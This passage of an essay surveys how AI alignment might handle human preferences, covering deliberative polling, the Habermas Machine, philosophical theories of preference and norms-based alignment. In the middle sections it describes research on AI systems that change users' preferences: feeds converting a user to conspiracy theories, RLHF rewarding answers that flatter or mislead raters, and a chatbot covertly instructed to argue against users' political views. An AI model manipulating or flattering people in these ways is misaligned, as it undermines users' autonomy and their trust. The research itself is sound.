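A year after the weekend, though, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group favoured him by only 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening", because participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers also predicted each participant's vote from answers given before the weekend, and were about right for most people. They were wrong mainly about participants with moderately left-leaning policy views,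 who chose Biden more often than predicted.

Small groups might also push their members towards conformity, extremes or the views of the most privileged. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for all three in a large set of such events and found no strong or regular pattern of any.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Even when discussion doesn't make people agree, it may lead them to arrange the options along the same line. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, give the example of choosing an energy source. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. If people see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, each has a favourite point on the line from coal to gas to wind and likes options less the further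 they are from it. Someone might then rank wind first, gas second and coal third, but nobody would rank coal first, wind second and gas third.

Rankings that all fit one such line are called single-peaked. Majority votes then can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

List and colleagues used rankings from nine events like the one in Dallas, covering thirteen issues. For each issue, they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. During the events, that share rose by an average of 13 percentage points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, such as how Texas should generate electricity. It didn't rise on the three prominent issues, which included the future of the British monarchy. The share rose by 15 points among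 participants who knew the most by the end and by 5 among the rest, so people weren't only copying politicians they liked.

Participants' agreement on the best option increased for only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. A shared line still helps anyone who has to combine preferences, because its middle position is easier to defend as a compromise. But the briefing papers may have supplied some of the lines. An organiser who presented energy as a choice between local jobs and imports might have produced an equally tidy pattern with a different option in the middle.

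### A machine as mediator

Deliberative events are slow and expensive. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 5,734 people that tested whether a language model could do part of the work. The researchers named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* explains the procedure. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses those rankings in a simulated election to choose a statement. The group reads the winning statement and writes criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised version in the same way. A round takes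 about 15 minutes.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer and less biased. The participants' opinions also moved closer together. A virtual assembly with a representative sample of the British public replicated these findings. After the round of criticism, the statements gave minority views somewhat more than proportional weight, and people will disagree about whether that is desirable.

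The system used a language model that was already dated in 2024, so a current one could probably write better statements, but that wouldn't answer every criticism. The model that predicts rankings may misread people who write in non-standard English, giving them less influence on the result without their knowing it. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic discussion depends. Participants in the experiment exchanged views through the machine without talking to one another. Tessler's group also found that sharing opinions alone left people as divided as before, so the machine's wording probably helped persuade participants.

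### Does discussion uncover preferences or make them?

If discussion uncovers what people wanted all along, their earlier answers were less accurate reports of the same preference, and a machine should rely more on what they say afterwards. If discussion creates new preferences, the Republicans in Dallas had one preference about refugees before the weekend and another after it, and neither was more accurate. A developer who chose the later one would need another reason, such as that people had reached it in a fair discussion with good information.

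The evidence fits a mixture of discovering existing preferences and constructing new ones. People who learn that gas is cleaner than coal may just see better how to get what they already wanted. But many may never have considered how much extra to pay for clean air, so they may have to form that preference during discussion. List and colleagues think that participants discovered a shared line for ordering the options where an obvious one existed, and otherwise constructed one. The return to earlier views in the ten months after Dallas is evidence against pure discovery, though people may have forgotten what they had learned.

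Fishkin and colleagues reply that the fading doesn't matter for public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a good reason for a company to use post-discussion answers when it writes general rules for a chatbot, but a weaker reason for a personal assistant to use them. Ten months later, the assistant would be acting on a view its user held for a weekend, even though he had mostly gone back to his old opinion.

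### When the machine changes what people want

A machine that talks to people every day can change their preferences as well as learn them. Reinforcement learning usually scores everything a machine does with one fixed reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the mathematics so that the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can change.

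In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. As he is now, he would score each exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. Suppose that leaving him alone scores 0 and that the system runs for ten days.

| Whose judgement counts | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
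| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | +1,000 |
| Bob as he is on each day | 0 | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 |

By the end, Bob is glad of what the system did, and he felt that way on nine days out of ten. A system that went by his final judgement would convert him even if it had only one day, while one that went by his judgement on each day would convert him if it had at least three.

Relying on Bob's original judgement protects him here, but it fails in other cases. If he had been a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, where each day would score −10 by his new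 standards.

Carroll and colleagues argue that designers make these choices unintentionally when they use current methods. Video and social media feeds that maximise clicks over time rely on the user's judgement on each day. Standard RLHF is closer to relying on the judgement at the end, because annotators rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Planning over a shorter period gives a system less opportunity to change people, but it can also leave later harm out of the calculation. A feed that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because users lose trust later.

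The scores also can't show which influences are acceptable. Suppose the daily exposure is a music lesson that a child hates at first and then loves. The scores in the table would be the same, but many parents would choose the lessons. A system therefore needs some other basis for judging which changes in preference are legitimate.

The study compares eight possible objectives, and each either encourages bad influence in some case or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person, including those the system could bring about, considers it at least as good as doing nothing. This rule protects Bob but also rules out the music lessons.

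### Choosing for a changed self

People face the same problem in their own lives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell points to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group. On Pettigrew's account, a person decides by giving each self a weight and adding up their weighted utilities.

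Suppose a man values his life in the city at 8 and thinks of life on a farm as worth 3, but would value the farm at 9 once he had settled there. If w is the weight of his future self, and his present self gets the rest, moving is worth

3 × (1 − w) + 9 × w.

Staying is worth 8 to both selves. With equal weights, moving is worth 6, so he should stay. He should move only if his future self gets more than five-sixths of the weight. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting these weights, which seems right when a man decides for himself. A machine deciding for him would also need the weights, and his past choices may not reveal them. The weighted sum also treats a love of farming the same whether he acquired it by living on a farm or a machine talked him into it.

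In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and that becoming one may change what she cares about. Paul therefore doubts that she can assign a value to parenthood in advance, and suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become. A machine with data on millions of parents could predict how satisfied she would be. But the prediction would describe her satisfaction after her values had changed, and she would still have to decide how much the new values should count now.

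Paul and Sunstein later applied the point to policies that steer people towards better choices "as judged by themselves". The woman may be glad of her choice whether or not she has a child. A machine could then steer her either way, and her later approval would seem to justify it.

### Covert and open persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how easily a chatbot can change people's opinions. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly split them into two groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other group kept the ordinary version, and at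 the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month, counted as a vote, by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open one.

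The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up the policy. The researchers chose a topic related to jobs and money and added features to encourage such conversations, yet 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the policy mentioned, and the rest usually saw only a few sentences about it. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities were no more persuaded than others. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

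These results are reassuring about a company that secretly gives a chatbot a political instruction, but less so about the systems that worry Carroll and colleagues. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot a restrained instruction and didn't train it on whether people changed their minds. A system that learns from millions of users which replies make them easier to please could influence them on whatever subjects they already discuss, without waiting for a chance to raise a particular topic. The comparison also somewhat overstates the lasting effect of open persuasion, because the researchers measured it straight after the conversation. In a side experiment about social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later.

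It is also hard to judge the quality of a change in opinion from its size. The open conversation, in which the chatbot argued only one side, moved opinion by 21 points, while a weekend of balanced discussion in Dallas moved Republicans by 31 points on refugees. Both supporters and opponents of a basic income shifted towards whichever position the chatbot argued for. They may have been giving way to pressure, or hearing good arguments for the first time, as Fishkin and colleagues believe happened in Dallas. A researcher could find out more by then giving the same people the case for their original view, and checking a few months later which opinion they had kept.

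## Philosophical arguments about which preferences should count

Even if designers knew a person's preferences exactly, they would still need a reason to build a machine that satisfies them. Experiments can show what people want but not whether they should get it, so philosophers test principles against cases, many of them invented. If a principle implies something that hardly anyone can accept, its defenders have to revise it or explain why the common reaction is wrong. One good counterexample can refute a principle that allows no exceptions, but it can't show how often exceptions arise.

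### The case for actual preferences

During his last illness, Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, retells the story while arguing that only a patient's own considered judgement can settle what is in his interest. A machine that minimised pain would have overruled Freud. Even if the drugs had made his last weeks better, many people would object out of respect for persons, because the decision was his.

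Another reason to go by people's actual preferences is that no theory of the good life commands general agreement, and feeling certain is a poor guide to what is good. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi observes that most people raised in slave-holding societies felt sure that their practices were right. He defends a principle of preference autonomy, by which a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, adds that it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving them things they don't care about and never will. A preference theory can explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everyone regardless of what they want, since nearly everyone does want them.

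The arguments from respect and modesty support different conclusions. Respect gives a machine a reason not to overrule people, even when they choose badly, but no duty to help them carry out those choices. Someone may have no right to take away a friend's dessert but can still decline to bake it. Modesty supports the stronger claim that getting what we want is what makes our lives go well. Most of the counterexamples challenge this claim.

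### False beliefs and distant events

In one of Heathwood's cases, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. It seems wrong to say that the pie would be good for him. Heathwood replies that it would be good in one respect but bad overall, because eating it would keep him from getting other things he wants. If the pie is worth 5 to him, and staying well and going hiking tomorrow are together worth 20, eating it leaves him 15 worse off. A machine that knew about the allergy could work this out from what he already wants.

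People can also be mistaken about means. Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B when only medicine A would work. Ron wants B only to get well, so a doctor who persuades him to take A serves a preference he already has. These replies are less useful for adaptive preferences, because someone who has learned to hope for little may have few other preferences that a bad job could frustrate.

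Some preferences are about events that never affect the person who has them. In a case Derek Parfit published in 1984, you meet a stranger with a dangerous illness and hope he recovers. You never see him again, and years later he is cured without your ever finding out. If satisfying a preference always benefits the person who has it, his cure made your life better, which is hard to believe.

One obvious fix is to count only people's preferences about their own lives, but it isn't clear which preferences those are. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, the philosopher R. M. Hare argues that people who cheat us harm us even if we never find out, and that breaking a promise to a dying man harms him. If he is right, an AI assistant that manages a dead woman's affairs can still wrong her.

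When a machine adds up preferences, it matters whether it includes people's preferences about other people's lives. Suppose two patients need the same treatment, and each values it at 50. One of them has a hundred well-wishers who each value his recovery at 1. If the machine counts their preferences, his total is 150 against the other patient's 50, and he gets the treatment because he is popular. Leaving out preferences about other people's lives prevents this, and little is lost as long as the machine counts everyone's own welfare directly.

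### What a better-informed person would want

Since Henry Sidgwick in the late nineteenth century, most preference theorists have dealt with mistakes by counting informed preferences instead of actual ones. Informed preferences are what people would prefer if they had full information and thought clearly. Richard Brandt's 1979 version keeps the desires that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Harsanyi contrasts a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, with her "true" preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

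Harsanyi applies the idea of informed preferences to drug addiction. If an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he gives in whenever the urge comes. The same is true if he decides, after equally careful thought, to carry on. Harsanyi also excludes preferences he considers spurious, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable.

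Nobody can observe an informed preference, as Harsanyi acknowledges, so a machine would have to predict it and could rarely check the prediction. The machine would also need a standard for which states of mind are rational, and Infante and colleagues' doubts about an inner rational agent apply to any such standard. Information also doesn't remove every odd preference. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. This man might know all the facts and still go on counting, and some preference theorists accept that doing so makes him no worse off.

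Correctly predicting what someone would want under different conditions can still lead to bad help. James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he had trained his palate, but that giving him caviar now would do him no favour. Peter Railton avoided this problem in his 1986 theory by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, uninformed person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His informed self would want him to want clear liquids.

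This informed self acts as an ideal adviser, but Heathwood notes that it might despise the actual person's ignorance and wish him ill. A theorist can stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person, but then the theory is circular, because it defines his good as whatever someone who wants his good would choose.

### Is there one informed viewpoint?

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people may have no reason to care what their ideal adviser wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must have empathy to know how this feels to them, and may then want her to stop. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care about the adviser's wish.

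Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. Suppose the woman must choose between a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity. One has to be a certain kind of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

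Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how the adviser would learn what each life is like. If the adviser lives the lives one after another, memories of the earlier ones change how it experiences the later ones. Nobody who remembers life in a big city can experience an Amish life as someone who has known nothing else does. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, it experiences each without the influence of the others, but the resulting views may conflict, and somebody still has to weigh them against each other.

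*Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument, replies that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. People compare lives imperfectly all the time, and an imperfect adviser could still be useful. Norlin similarly points out that Rosati's objections apply to full information. They may not apply to a theory based only on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing.

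These replies are a good defense of a machine that gives advice. It can tell the man about his allergy without simulating an all-knowing version of him, and he can then decide for himself. But the replies don't show that there is always a correct answer for the machine to find. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would regret either marrying or staying single. Marrying would raise her standards so much that she would wish she had stayed single, but if she stayed single, she would wish she had married. She could know all this in advance and still have no stable viewpoint from which to choose.

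### Malicious preferences

Some informed preferences are cruel. A man may know exactly how much his revenge would hurt a rival and want it more for that reason. Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the sum of utilities that a utilitarian tries to maximise. He argues that utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This is consistent with preference autonomy, because revenge might satisfy the man without giving anyone else a reason to help him get it.

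It is hard to say which preferences are malicious. Harsanyi notes that an earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion, but Harsanyi leaves the problem for another occasion. This gap is serious because resentment can be hard to tell from a sense of justice. The responder who turned down $2 out of $10 in the ultimatum game may have felt either. A machine that classified her dislike of being behind as envy and removed it would accept such offers on her behalf, while one that classified it as fairness would reject them. Her choices can't show which classification is right.

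### Choosing against one's own interest

The economist Amartya Sen objected to using a single preference ranking for each person. His essay *Rational Fools* (1977) contrasts two ways of caring about others. In sympathy, another person's suffering makes us feel worse, so helping them also helps us. In commitment, we act because we think we should, even if another option would leave us better off.

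A woman with a free Saturday could go to a concert, visit a lonely aunt, or keep her promise to work at a polling station.

| | Her own interest | Sympathy | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Visit to her aunt | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| Polling station | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

Suppose a woman works at a polling station out of duty, although she doesn't enjoy checking names against a list. A machine that keeps one ranking of her preferences will put the polling station first, which correctly describes her choice. If it also uses this ranking to measure her welfare, it will wrongly infer that she enjoys the work and sign her up for more. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Sen wrote that a person who really had just one ranking for interest, welfare, duty and choice would be "a bit of a fool".

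Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one ethical and one personal. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains Sen's objection that this leaves open what to do when the two conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. The woman might think it best to act on duty, next best to act on sympathy and worst to act on interest alone, even if she doesn't always act on duty. A machine with this information could remind her of her promise without suggesting that she would enjoy keeping it.

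Sen later went further, arguing in *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality* that people can reasonably follow rules that take them beyond their own goals, even unselfish ones. A passenger might lower the window blind so that her neighbour can play a computer game, even though she thinks the game is a waste of time. She does so because she doesn't think her own goals should always take priority, not because she has adopted his. An assistant that pressed every one of her goals when negotiating for her would misrepresent her.

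Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, accepts much of this but thinks economists should keep one notion of preference and study the many things that shape it. On this view, the woman prefers going to the polling station, all things considered, and duty is part of the explanation. This notion works well for a machine that carries out her choices. A machine that adds up welfare, or checks whether its advice leaves her better off, also needs a ranking of the options by her own interest, even if that ranking isn't called a preference.

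### Options that cannot be ranked

Even a single ranking may have gaps. Suppose a student could become a lawyer or a clarinettist. She knows a lot about both careers, and neither seems better to her. Adding $500 a year to the lawyer's salary clearly makes law better than it was, but she still doesn't think it is better than music. If she had valued the two careers equally, the extra money would have made her prefer law.

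The small-improvement argument concerns a person who judges that neither a law career nor a music career is better than the other, that a raise would improve the law career, and that law with the raise is still not better than music. A reward function that gives each career a single number, u, cannot represent all three judgements. The first requires u(law) = u(music) and the second requires u(law with raise) > u(law), so u(law with raise) > u(music), which contradicts the third. Joseph Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks that people can compare them, but that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

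A sceptic can reply that one career is better and the student just doesn't know which. Her choices won't easily settle this. If the raise is worth 0.1 to her and β is 1, a softmax chooser who valued the careers equally would pick law with the raise 52.5% of the time, and it would take well over a thousand choices to tell that from 50%. But some experimental evidence supports gaps in preferences. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference can't explain.

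A machine can represent gaps in a person's preferences by keeping several scores for each option. Suppose it scores law 9 for security and 3 for creativity, and music 3 and 9. The student thinks security deserves between 30% and 70% of the weight, and the machine ranks one career above another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. At 30%, law scores 4.8 and music 7.2, and at 70% the scores are reversed, so neither ranks above the other. If a raise lifts law's security score to 9.1, law with the raise ranks above law without it, but still not above music. The machine can still rule out a job that scores 3 for security and 4 for creativity, because law scores higher at every weight.

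Some decision theorists object that people with gaps in their preferences are open to exploitation. The student might swap law with the raise for music, since neither is better, and then swap music for law without the raise, which is worse than what she started with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* answers that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down.

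### Norms for a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude in the same paper that preferences are good evidence of what matters to people but the wrong target for AI. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, judging options by separate standards, such as honesty or comfort, and trading these off where they can before choosing. Within a narrow task, such as buying groceries, people are usually willing to make the trade-offs, and a single score works well enough, but it works much less well for an assistant that helps with a person's whole life.

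Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed to or would agree to. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road. A good general assistant would admit when it is unsure what its user wants and stay neutral when the user is choosing between incomparable careers. It would also let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and respect other people's interests. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it. These two judgments can differ. Most users might say that they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but many of them might also say that it shouldn't.

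Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A system that satisfies actual preferences would give her the answers. One that satisfies informed preferences might do the same, because she could know all the facts and still want an easy pass in a subject she will never use. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, the assistant would also consider her teachers and classmates. If the agreed norms for assistants prohibit helping people cheat, it would refuse to write the answers and offer to explain the material.

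### Explicit models of values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the exam case to criticise a different approach, in which many developers now give chatbots written principles such as "be helpful". That principle could justify giving the answers, explaining the ideas behind them, or refusing, and its wording doesn't settle which. The paper argues that AI systems, and the companies and governments around them, should use "thick models of value". These record what people value or which norms they accept, why, and how those values and norms are connected.

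For the student, such a model might record that she wants the grade as a means to something else, that she values understanding the subject for its own sake, and that the rule against outside help exists so that grades reflect students' own work. The system would again explain the material and withhold the answers. Because the model includes the reason for the rule, the system could also infer that she is allowed to practice with last year's exam. She could inspect the record and correct anything it got wrong about her.

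The most developed example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when deciding how to answer her. Some first wanted the chatbot to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion, but came to focus on helping her consult more experienced people and connect the choice to her faith. Participants then judged which values would be wiser to follow in her situation. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

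That figure is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that the interview found values they already held, since a skilled interviewer could also have led them to those values. Someone who believes in obeying scripture might say that the method replaced her value with a vaguer one. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical" and list as an open question whether values collected in this way can reliably guide a system's behaviour.

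### Who writes the norms?

Defenders of preferences can reply that the exam case counts only against satisfying one user's preferences, not against counting everybody's. If the student would gain 5 by cheating and thirty classmates would each lose 0.3, the total would fall by 4, so the machine should refuse. They can add, with Hausman, that people's preferences already reflect their values and norms. Norms also conflict, so a system that follows them still has to weigh them against each other.

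Their most serious worry is that norms give power to whoever writes them, which may be a company, a government or a confident majority. Counting preferences gives each person a say whether or not others approve of her reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. Edelman and colleagues give the example of AI moderators that enforce a rule against slurs by banning members of minorities who use the words about themselves. The people the rule was meant to protect don't want it, which is the clearest sign that it has failed.

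Letting the public write the norms only partly answers this worry. Li warns that the quality of the norms may depend on a community's institutions for discussion and voting, so well-organised groups could end up with better norms than poor ones. Where people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that those people would hypothetically accept. But whoever predicts what people would accept then has much of the power, which is also a problem for Gabriel's search for fair principles.

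Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the good counterargument that adding up preferences also requires someone to decide how one person's utility compares with another's. They think people will agree more easily on rules of conduct than on these comparisons. Developers also write norms whenever they tell annotators what counts as a good answer.

A person's preferences have the strongest claim to count when the outcome falls mainly on that person, as with Freud's painkillers. The claim weakens as the choice burdens other people more. In those cases an AI system needs norms, and the preferences of the people affected are evidence of whether the norms are acceptable. Someone still has to decide which cases are of which kind. A school could consult its students and teachers about take-home exams, but the chatbot's developer would decide whether to enforce the school's rule.
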